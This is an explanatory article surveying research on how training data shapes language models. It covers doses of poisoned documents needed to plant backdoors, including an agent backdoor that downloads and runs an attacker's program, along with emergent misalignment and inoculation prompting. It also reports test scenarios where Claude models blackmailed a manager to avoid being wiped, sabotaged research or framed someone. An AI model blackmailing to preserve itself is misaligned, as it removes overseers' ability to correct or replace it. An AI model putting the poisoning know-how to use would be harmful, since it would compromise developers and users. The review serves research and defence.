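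Developers use large amounts of synthetic text. K2-Horizon's pretraining data included a great deal of it, and the models did not collapse. A developer who chooses what to generate and checks the results is less likely to cause collapse than in Shumailov's experiments, where each model trained on whatever the previous one wrote. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which training a model on its own output made its mathematics or code more accurate but its answers less varied. A developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the loss of variety.

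### A little poison in the library

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some offensive text in training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the total, and the amount of clean text was the same for every model.

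The models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more toxic text. But they were also better at recognizing it, and several methods for making a model less toxic worked better on them. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
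| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, and it is also the key to the proposed mechanism. A model represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and concepts that seldom appear in training may end up with directions close to those of other concepts. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its worst overlap:

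entanglement = largest |cos(angle)| with any other concept's direction

Suppose the direction for toxicity is 60 degrees from the one for medical vocabulary. The cosine is 0.5, so pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 5 units away from medical vocabulary. At 84 degrees, the side effect is only about 1 unit.

In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled with the others as the network was trained on more examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers detected toxic text from the internal activity more accurately if the model had been trained on 4chan data. This supports the explanation, though the average improvement was only about one percentage point.

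Side effects still limited how strongly the team could steer the models. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, so the fairer comparison is between weak steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and also predicted text better. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the mixture, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The best share might be quite different for a larger model, and the team trained each mixture only twice.

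Later work supports the idea in part. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) lists several studies in which exposure to toxic text made models better at identifying it or easier to align. Its own experiments filtered out knowledge of a subject, such as medicine, instead of offensive language. Removing the relevant tokens made it easier to teach the model to refuse questions on that subject, whereas removing whole documents made it harder. Its proposed explanation is that a model can easily tell a subject it was trained on from one it wasn't, but needs exposure to offensive sentences to judge whether a sentence is offensive.

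*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) took the opposite approach and rewrote toxic passages before training. This made models much less toxic with a negligible effect on other tasks, although the rewriting sometimes flattened sarcasm and strong emotion. Developers who can't rely on careful post-training, for instance because they release a model for others to adapt, may well prefer rewriting toxic text to adding 4chan data.

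### How much, and when

Large models can tolerate a lot of nonsense in their training data, but Mohri and colleagues don't expect them to tolerate falsehoods that look like good text. A model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. To estimate how common such text is, they searched the raw web for pages related to exam questions. For each astronomy question, they found an average of about 2 pages that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. At that ratio the errors should do little harm, but the search covered only a few subjects, and there are surely topics on which most pages are wrong.

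The timing of bad data can matter more than the amount. Llama 3 had trained on about 15 trillion tokens before Xing and colleagues gave it 1.2 million tokens of posts, less than a ten-millionth as much. The posts did so much damage because they came last, with little later training to correct their effects. Mohri's models trained on a much higher proportion of junk, but they trained on ordinary text alongside it.

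Xing and colleagues tried to repair the damage with up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text, or with ten times as many instruction-following examples as before. The instruction examples helped more. The table shows the gap in points between the junk-trained model and the original, before the repairs and after the most effective one.

| Test | Gap before repair | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|
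| Science questions | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Finding things in long texts | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk score | 27.4 | 17.4 |

The reasoning problem hardly improved. Feedback from a stronger model did bring the rate of skipped reasoning back to about normal, which again suggests that much of the underlying ability remained. The repairs were also tiny compared with pretraining, so they can't show whether a few billion tokens of clean text would have fixed the remaining damage.

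Toxic behaviour can also survive further training on non-toxic text. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), such training made older models less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but the right prompt could still bring it out. Post-training has become much more thorough since then. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which filtered discussion of AI out of the pretraining data, the difference in misaligned behaviour between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. In Xing's study, the models were trained on junk data after their safety training, and the instruction examples that followed did not undo the harm. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about the quality of fresh web posts when updating a finished model than when mixing the same posts into pretraining.

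## Experiments with poisoned data

Junk text does most of its damage when there is a lot of it or when it comes last in training. But if the mathematics of planted examples carries over to language models, clean text that never contains a backdoor's trigger shouldn't dilute the backdoor. Researchers have tested this by poisoning text and training language models on it.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

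Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly short documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs nearly that many.

The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. It trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing power. Extra copies of the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and data. Each combination got 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random, and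 the team ran everything three times:

8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

The planted documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly broken down.

With 250 planted documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor never took hold. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the training text was tiny:

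250 × 1,680 = 420,000 planted tokens

smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave it no protection.

The number of documents needed was only roughly constant. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the other three models' perplexity by roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the final increases were much closer across the four sizes. The charts also suggest that 100 documents failed because the two largest models began to respond to the trigger only after about 100 to 125 planted documents, and the smallest needed somewhat more.

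### Why the number matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on planted examples. They explored this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its original training, using mixtures of clean and planted text. In some runs every batch contained planted examples, and in others only every second or fifth batch did. Planted examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch.

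The total number of planted examples again mattered most. But when the team packed more of them into each batch, the model needed more in total. Bunched examples share a training step. With batches of 1,024 examples:

102 planted examples in each of five batches: 510 examples, five steps

512 planted examples in one batch: 512 examples, one step

Developers shuffle their training data, which scatters an attacker's few hundred planted web pages across a very long training run. This is the more effective arrangement, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything to get it.

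Training the model on more clean text first didn't make it more resistant either. The team poisoned copies of the Pythia model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, using the same learning rate each time. Four batches of planted text were enough to install the backdoor in every copy.

A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which might weaken a backdoor, but it also learns more from each example. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out in the models tested, but they might not always do so. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, trained on about 127 times as many tokens as the largest model in this experiment.

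### Planting examples in fine-tuning

Developers sometimes buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and one of those contractors might be an attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples it took to create the backdoor.

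They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German. The backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formulas that the team fitted to the fine-tuning results, a hundredfold increase in data adds only a handful to the number needed. (The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results.)

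The order of the examples mattered a good deal in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. When the poisoned examples all came last, the attack worked with about 100 of them at a constant learning rate, but it was much less successful if the rate fell during training. A low learning rate at the end reduces how much the model learns from the last examples, whether they are poisoned or clean.

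### Less than the headlines suggest

Models poisoned with 250 corrupted files wrote normally unless the prompt contained the trigger, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* was therefore wrong to say that 250 such files can make advanced models "collapse instantly", and Fortune (2025) was wrong to report that the largest models on the market were affected.

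The German backdoor slowly weakened when the team trained the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, so the experiments did not show permanent damage. The rate depended on how the team had planted the backdoor. Clean training also made one model's backdoor harder to discover by accident. Just after poisoning, that model sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected these mistakes.

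Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs may not stay nearly constant for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

### Which backdoors outlast post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested whether poisoning persists through post-training (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was planted. They then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary post-training. The attacker couldn't influence post-training and didn't know the format of the conversations used in it.

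Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model answer with gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made the model repeat everything in its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more text this way than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written attack. The third attack planted false beliefs.

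The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models complied no more often than clean ones, but they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the backdoor was not completely gone. The team suspects that the models, which had only about 5% of the usual training for their family, may have been too weak to learn such a complex response.

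Zhang and colleagues tested smaller doses only for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of the data (a million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly's team found the threshold for its own gibberish attack to be between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The two results look quite similar in tokens, although the documents differed in length and only Zhang's team tested the models after post-training.

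### False beliefs have competition

Unlike a backdoor, which affects only people whose prompts contain the trigger, a false belief can mislead anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues planted answers to 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After post-training, the models tended to favour the planted answers, even when the questions were reworded.

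Honest text can contradict a false belief, so the attacker has to plant enough text to outweigh the honest text. If Zhang's team divided its planted text evenly, each of the 100 comparisons got about a million tokens, more than twice as much as Souly's team needed for a whole backdoor. Zhang's experiment doesn't show how well smaller amounts would have worked.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced only 0.001% of the tokens in a popular collection of training text with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors. They did as well as unpoisoned models on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

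This small dose had a modest effect. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information.

A share of all training text can also look misleadingly small next to a single subject. TechSpot says that the researchers worked with 60 medical topics, which together appeared in about 4.5% of the documents. If the planted text was all about one average topic, its share of the material on that topic was much higher than 0.001%:

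4.5% ÷ 60 = 0.075% of documents per topic

0.001 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 1.3%, or about one part in 75

A small increase in errors is expected if the model repeats claims about as often as they appear in its training text. But this doesn't explain why models trained on larger amounts of poisoned data also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted.

Alber's team estimated that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for under $100. The estimate keeps the planted share of the training data at 0.001%, which is reasonable for a false belief because accurate text can dilute it. The same method would probably overstate the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger.

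### From words to actions

An agent that runs commands on a user's computer can do more harm than a chatbot that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were planted. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to work as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

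The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's ordinary request. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, for the more effective of two kinds of planted text.

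| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures don't mean that the largest agent obeyed the trigger 92.7% of the time. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per try would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 ≈ 0.93

Hu and colleagues justify counting this way by arguing that many users may encounter the trigger and the attacker needs only one success. An unpoisoned agent never issued the command. The poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and they scored about the same as clean models on general tests.

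Planted documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact worked much better than planted examples of an agent obeying the trigger. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the documents and 3.2% with the examples. The team tentatively suggests that clean post-training easily replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact. If so, the backdoor is a kind of false belief that no honest document happens to contradict.

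When the team reduced the dose to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare trigger. That figure comes from a single run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues, so the amount of planted text an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behaviour. (Hu and colleagues cite Souly's work as showing that backdoors survive post-training, but it doesn't show this.)

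The rise with model size is worrying, and the team expects much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but its evidence covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters and one fixed command. The training also left out mid-training, a stage that might weaken the backdoor.

Ordinary language has also worked as a trigger in fine-tuning. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on data that paired prompts in African American English with toxic replies. The models' replies to prompts in that dialect became more toxic, while their replies to standard American English changed comparatively little. Because the trigger was a dialect, a search for strange strings of characters would not have found it.

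### Keeping poison out

A filter has to catch almost everything if a few hundred documents are enough. Suppose that 100 planted documents are too few to create a backdoor and an attacker plants 10,000. The filter then has to remove at least 99% of them:

1 − 100 ÷ 10,000 = 99%

How hard it is to filter out poisoned documents depends on what they look like. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters might catch gibberish or openly toxic text, but most would miss ordinary English sentences promoting a product. Hu's most effective documents were also ordinary prose.

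Filters may still do better than these experiments suggest, because the main pretraining experiments put the planted text straight into the training data. On the real web, a page can affect a model only if a developer's software collects it and keeps it through several rounds of selection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much planted text makes it through. They looked at public discussion pages, where anyone can post, and concluded that attacks through them are feasible, but that researchers can't judge this kind of danger without such an estimate.

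Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get their text into a training set than to write enough of it.

Another way to reduce the risk is to trace where text comes from. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This would make it harder to plant documents in bulk, but trusted sources aren't always safe. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the medical literature contains outdated treatments even when nobody has tampered with it. Hu's team didn't test how much tracing sources would help.

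### Training poison out again

Developers can also hope that later training will remove whatever the filters miss. The results so far are mixed.

| What the poison taught | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Chatbot post-training | Survived |
| Obeying harmful requests, planted in pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Chatbot post-training, including safety | No measurable rise in harmful replies |
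| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | More pretraining on clean text | Faded slowly |
| Obeying harmful requests, planted early in fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Up to 100,000 clean examples | Nearly disappeared |
| Medical falsehoods (Alber and colleagues) | Instruction examples | Little improvement |
| Running a malicious command (Hu and colleagues) | Agent post-training | Survived |

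The studies in the table differ in too many ways to show why later training worked better in some than in others. One plausible explanation is that later training works best when it covers the planted behaviour. Safety training is full of harmful requests and refusals, so it directly targets a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests. The clean data for Hu's agents taught them to use a command line, but contained little that would train away a rule about one file path.

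Adversarial training applies this idea deliberately. Developers train a model on examples like those an attacker would use, paired with the responses the developers want. Souly and colleagues tried something similar against the German backdoor by training already poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the Pythia model.

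The defenders needed to know what the trigger made the model do, though not what the trigger was. A developer who didn't know what behavior an attacker had planted would have to guess. The test on GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have been easy, because the backdoor came from fine-tuning, which probably changed only a small part of the model.

The timing of such examples seems to matter. In the Llama experiment, the fine-tuning data paired each planted example of the model complying with a harmful request that contained the trigger with an example of it refusing a harmful request that didn't. The refusals didn't prevent the backdoor, because the model could fit both sets of examples by refusing unless it saw the trigger. They may have helped to hide the backdoor from safety tests that lacked the trigger. In the German experiment, the corrective examples came after the poisoned ones and weren't mixed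 with more of them.

Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuned backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

To study this at full scale, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors in a large training run and check which remain at the end. Since the developer would know every trigger, it could measure how well its ordinary training removes each kind of backdoor.

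### Checking what the model does

Some defences don't require the developer to find the poison. Alber and colleagues compared medical claims in a model's output with a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. According to the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, about 19% of its warnings were false alarms. This approach suits medicine because such a database exists, but would be harder to apply to a subject without one.

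For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. Developers can limit which commands an agent may use, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person to approve risky steps. Such checks can work even if nobody knows about the backdoor, because a malicious command has to reach the computer whatever the trigger was. The team didn't measure how often these checks would stop their attack.

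The same checks could guard against hostile instructions that an agent trained on clean data reads in a web page or document while working. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for agents and tools that retrieve documents, such instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. An attacker who can place instructions where an agent will read them doesn't have to wait for a developer to train on them.

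## Experiments on how training data shape a model's character

Parents usually want a lesson to carry over, so that a child who learns not to grab a brother's toys also becomes fairer about other things, whereas someone who plants a backdoor wants one particular behaviour. Nobody has raised an AI in a family to see whether its lessons spread this way. The closest test so far is to change the moral content of a model's training data and measure how the model behaves on subjects the data never mention.

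### From insecure code to hostility

The best-known result comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming examples where the assistant's code contained security holes. As expected, the models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic or hostile answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call conduct that goes against what a model's developers intend "misaligned", and they call its spread from one narrow subject to others "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

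Two comparisons narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't make models hostile, so training on code isn't enough by itself. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class didn't make them hostile either. The second comparison is more informative because the model still learned to write vulnerable code. Only the assistant's apparent motive had changed, since it was now helping with a class rather than carelessly or maliciously giving someone vulnerable code without saying so.

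Perhaps the model learns the motive behind the bad examples. It encounters many characters in pretraining, and post-training then teaches it to play one, a helpful and honest assistant. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the bad examples shift the model away from that character altogether. This may be an efficient way to reduce the training error, because a model that becomes somewhat more malicious in general becomes more likely to write each of the thousands of insecure programs.

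One of the team's experiments makes this harder to believe. They trained a model on harmless but eccentric tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became misaligned on other subjects. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues think the model somehow infers ill will from the answers. It might instead learn to be contrary, which would produce both odd tastes and hostile opinions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

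### Making the bad behaviour a request

If presenting bad code as a classroom request can stop it from affecting the rest of a model's behaviour, other bad examples might also do less harm when the prompt asks for them. Tan and colleagues use this idea in a technique they call inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, they add a line to each example's prompt asking for the unwanted trait, then leave that line out when they test the model.

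Their simplest demonstration used answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally picks up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the examples began with an instruction about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

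The formula for the training error shows why this might work. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 1%, and the instruction raises that to 90%:

without the instruction: −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6

with the instruction: −ln(0.90) ≈ 0.1

Gradient descent pushes up the score of the correct word in proportion to one minus its probability. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of the correct Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then has little left to change, because the model already speaks Spanish when told to. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model learns those in the usual way.

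The approach also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their examples were much less misaligned than models trained without it, whether the examples showed insecure code, cheating on a task's scoring or eccentric tastes. They still learned the narrow habit in the examples, so a model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code.

The line has to describe the trait. A line that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another test, the team first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. An inoculation that relied on a made-up association like this worked only after the model had learned it. Both results suggest that the line's meaning matters and that adding arbitrary text is not enough.

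Inoculation also weakened a backdoor. Half of a set of 12,000 programming examples contained a trigger and insecure code, and a model trained on the set gave misaligned answers when the trigger appeared. The model gave far fewer of these answers when it was trained with a line saying that it behaved unusually if the prompt contained an unusual token. The line named neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so a developer who only suspected a backdoor could add it, whereas Souly and colleagues' corrective examples required the developer to know what the trigger made the model do. The line would probably help less against a trigger made of ordinary words, such as the file path in Hu's experiment.

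Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Some prompts still brought out broad misalignment, including "You write insecure code", which the team hadn't used in training and which doesn't ask for hostility. Tan and colleagues can't explain this. Models trained on the classroom examples showed a similar pattern, so even the harmless-looking comparison data in Betley's experiment may have had a lasting effect on the models.

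### Traits in strings of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from training examples even when a developer couldn't detect it by reading them, an effect called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers never mention cats, but the student sometimes took on the obsession. Asked about its favourite animal, it might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

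A filter that searched for mentions of cats would pass every line of this data. To catch the problem, the developer would have to know which model had generated the numbers and what that model was like. Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation may help here too.

It is unclear how widespread the danger is. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it has also appeared in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the risk may be smaller when developers train all of a model's parameters on synthetic text, as they do in pretraining. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't check whether this explanation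 applies to the GPT models.

### Teaching by giving advice

Bad examples can spread, so good ones might too. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the team shaping the character of Anthropic's model Claude, argues in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that developers should teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". She traces Claude's traits to its training, much as other people trace a person's traits to childhood.

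Researchers at Anthropic have compared several ways of teaching Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts with a failure in a fictional test, in which a model reads a company's email and learns that a manager who is having an affair is about to wipe the model. Claude models of the time sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the manager called off the wipe.

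The team first tried to fix this by training the model on similar dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI avoided misconduct, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these. They then tried other kinds of data. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

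| Extra training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training a model to copy good behaviour did little by itself. Including the reasons for that behaviour helped far more, with about the same amount of text. To get those reasons, the team had a model write replies under extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and opposing deception. They then deleted the instructions before training.

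The most surprising result comes from the advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI takes no action. But 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test.

The advice had to be good for the extra training to help much. In the last step of preparing it, a model compared each reply with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the reply to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

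Drilling also didn't reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used similar drills on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such drills. Drilling makes the test unreliable as a warning, because a model can learn to pass it without learning to behave well in other situations.

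One prompt used by Kutasov and colleagues works like inoculation in reverse, telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They note that putting it before well-behaved replies makes training on them reduce misconduct more. This fits the idea that models learn more from surprising examples. A well-behaved reply is less likely after a ruthless instruction, so training on it has more to change.

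### Stories about better machines

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training might have rewarded it by accident, training for ability might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now favour the third explanation. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chats, with no examples of an agent using tools, so in the email test the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in that kind of story would do.

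In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character of Claude, and the model didn't always treat itself as that character.

Better fiction might reduce bad behavior that models may have learned partly from fiction. The team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs live up to it, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, narrating the AI's thoughts as it set a boundary or dealt with self-criticism. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 such stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the stories' emphasis on mental health mattered,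 or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the model's behaviour kept improving. This is encouraging, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the stories also promoted.

### How pretraining text portrays AI

Those stories came after ordinary pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining*, a study led by the group Geodesic Research, varied the pretraining text itself. The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents were about AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth model's were about AIs behaving well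 in them.

Each model read that it was an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

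| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret because random guessing would produce the bad action half the time, and the rise didn't appear on the other questions. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had a much clearer effect, which carried over to questions the documents weren't written for. It also worked better than removing discussion of AI from the training data. The team points out that many of these documents show an AI considering the bad action before rejecting it, whereas the filtered data contained few such situations. This resembles the finding that some toxic text in pretraining can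 make a model easier to correct.

All four models then had the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Training on the text about well-behaved AIs also lowered average scores on tests of ability by about 2 to 4 points.

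Starting early made little difference, so there is no sign of a critical period for this kind of lesson. Aydin and colleagues had proposed including values from the start of training, but adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well. Models trained this way saw only about a tenth as many of these documents as models that got them throughout. After post-training, they chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the models that got the documents throughout. The team could train each version only once, so even that gap may be due to chance.

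Good reading had a limit, though. It did not protect models against emergent misalignment when the team later trained them on narrow bad examples.

Documents about how a model should behave can also change what it learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a behavioural specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could learn different values from identical examples. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, and the earlier documents seem to help determine which rule the model adopts. This may be one reason why explanations worked so much better than examples alone for Kutasov's team.

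### Lessons that stay where they were taught

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports more discouraging results with the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse in situations resembling the documents, but this effect tended to vanish after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, it made no substantial difference whether the model had read about good AIs or bad ones.

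Differences in post-training may explain the disagreement. The Geodesic team didn't train its models to reason, and Kutasov's team rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas training for reasoning usually rewards correct answers. Choosing between two actions in a short quiz is also very different from carrying out a task with tools, so the quiz may have measured what a model has read about AI assistants more than how it would act as one.

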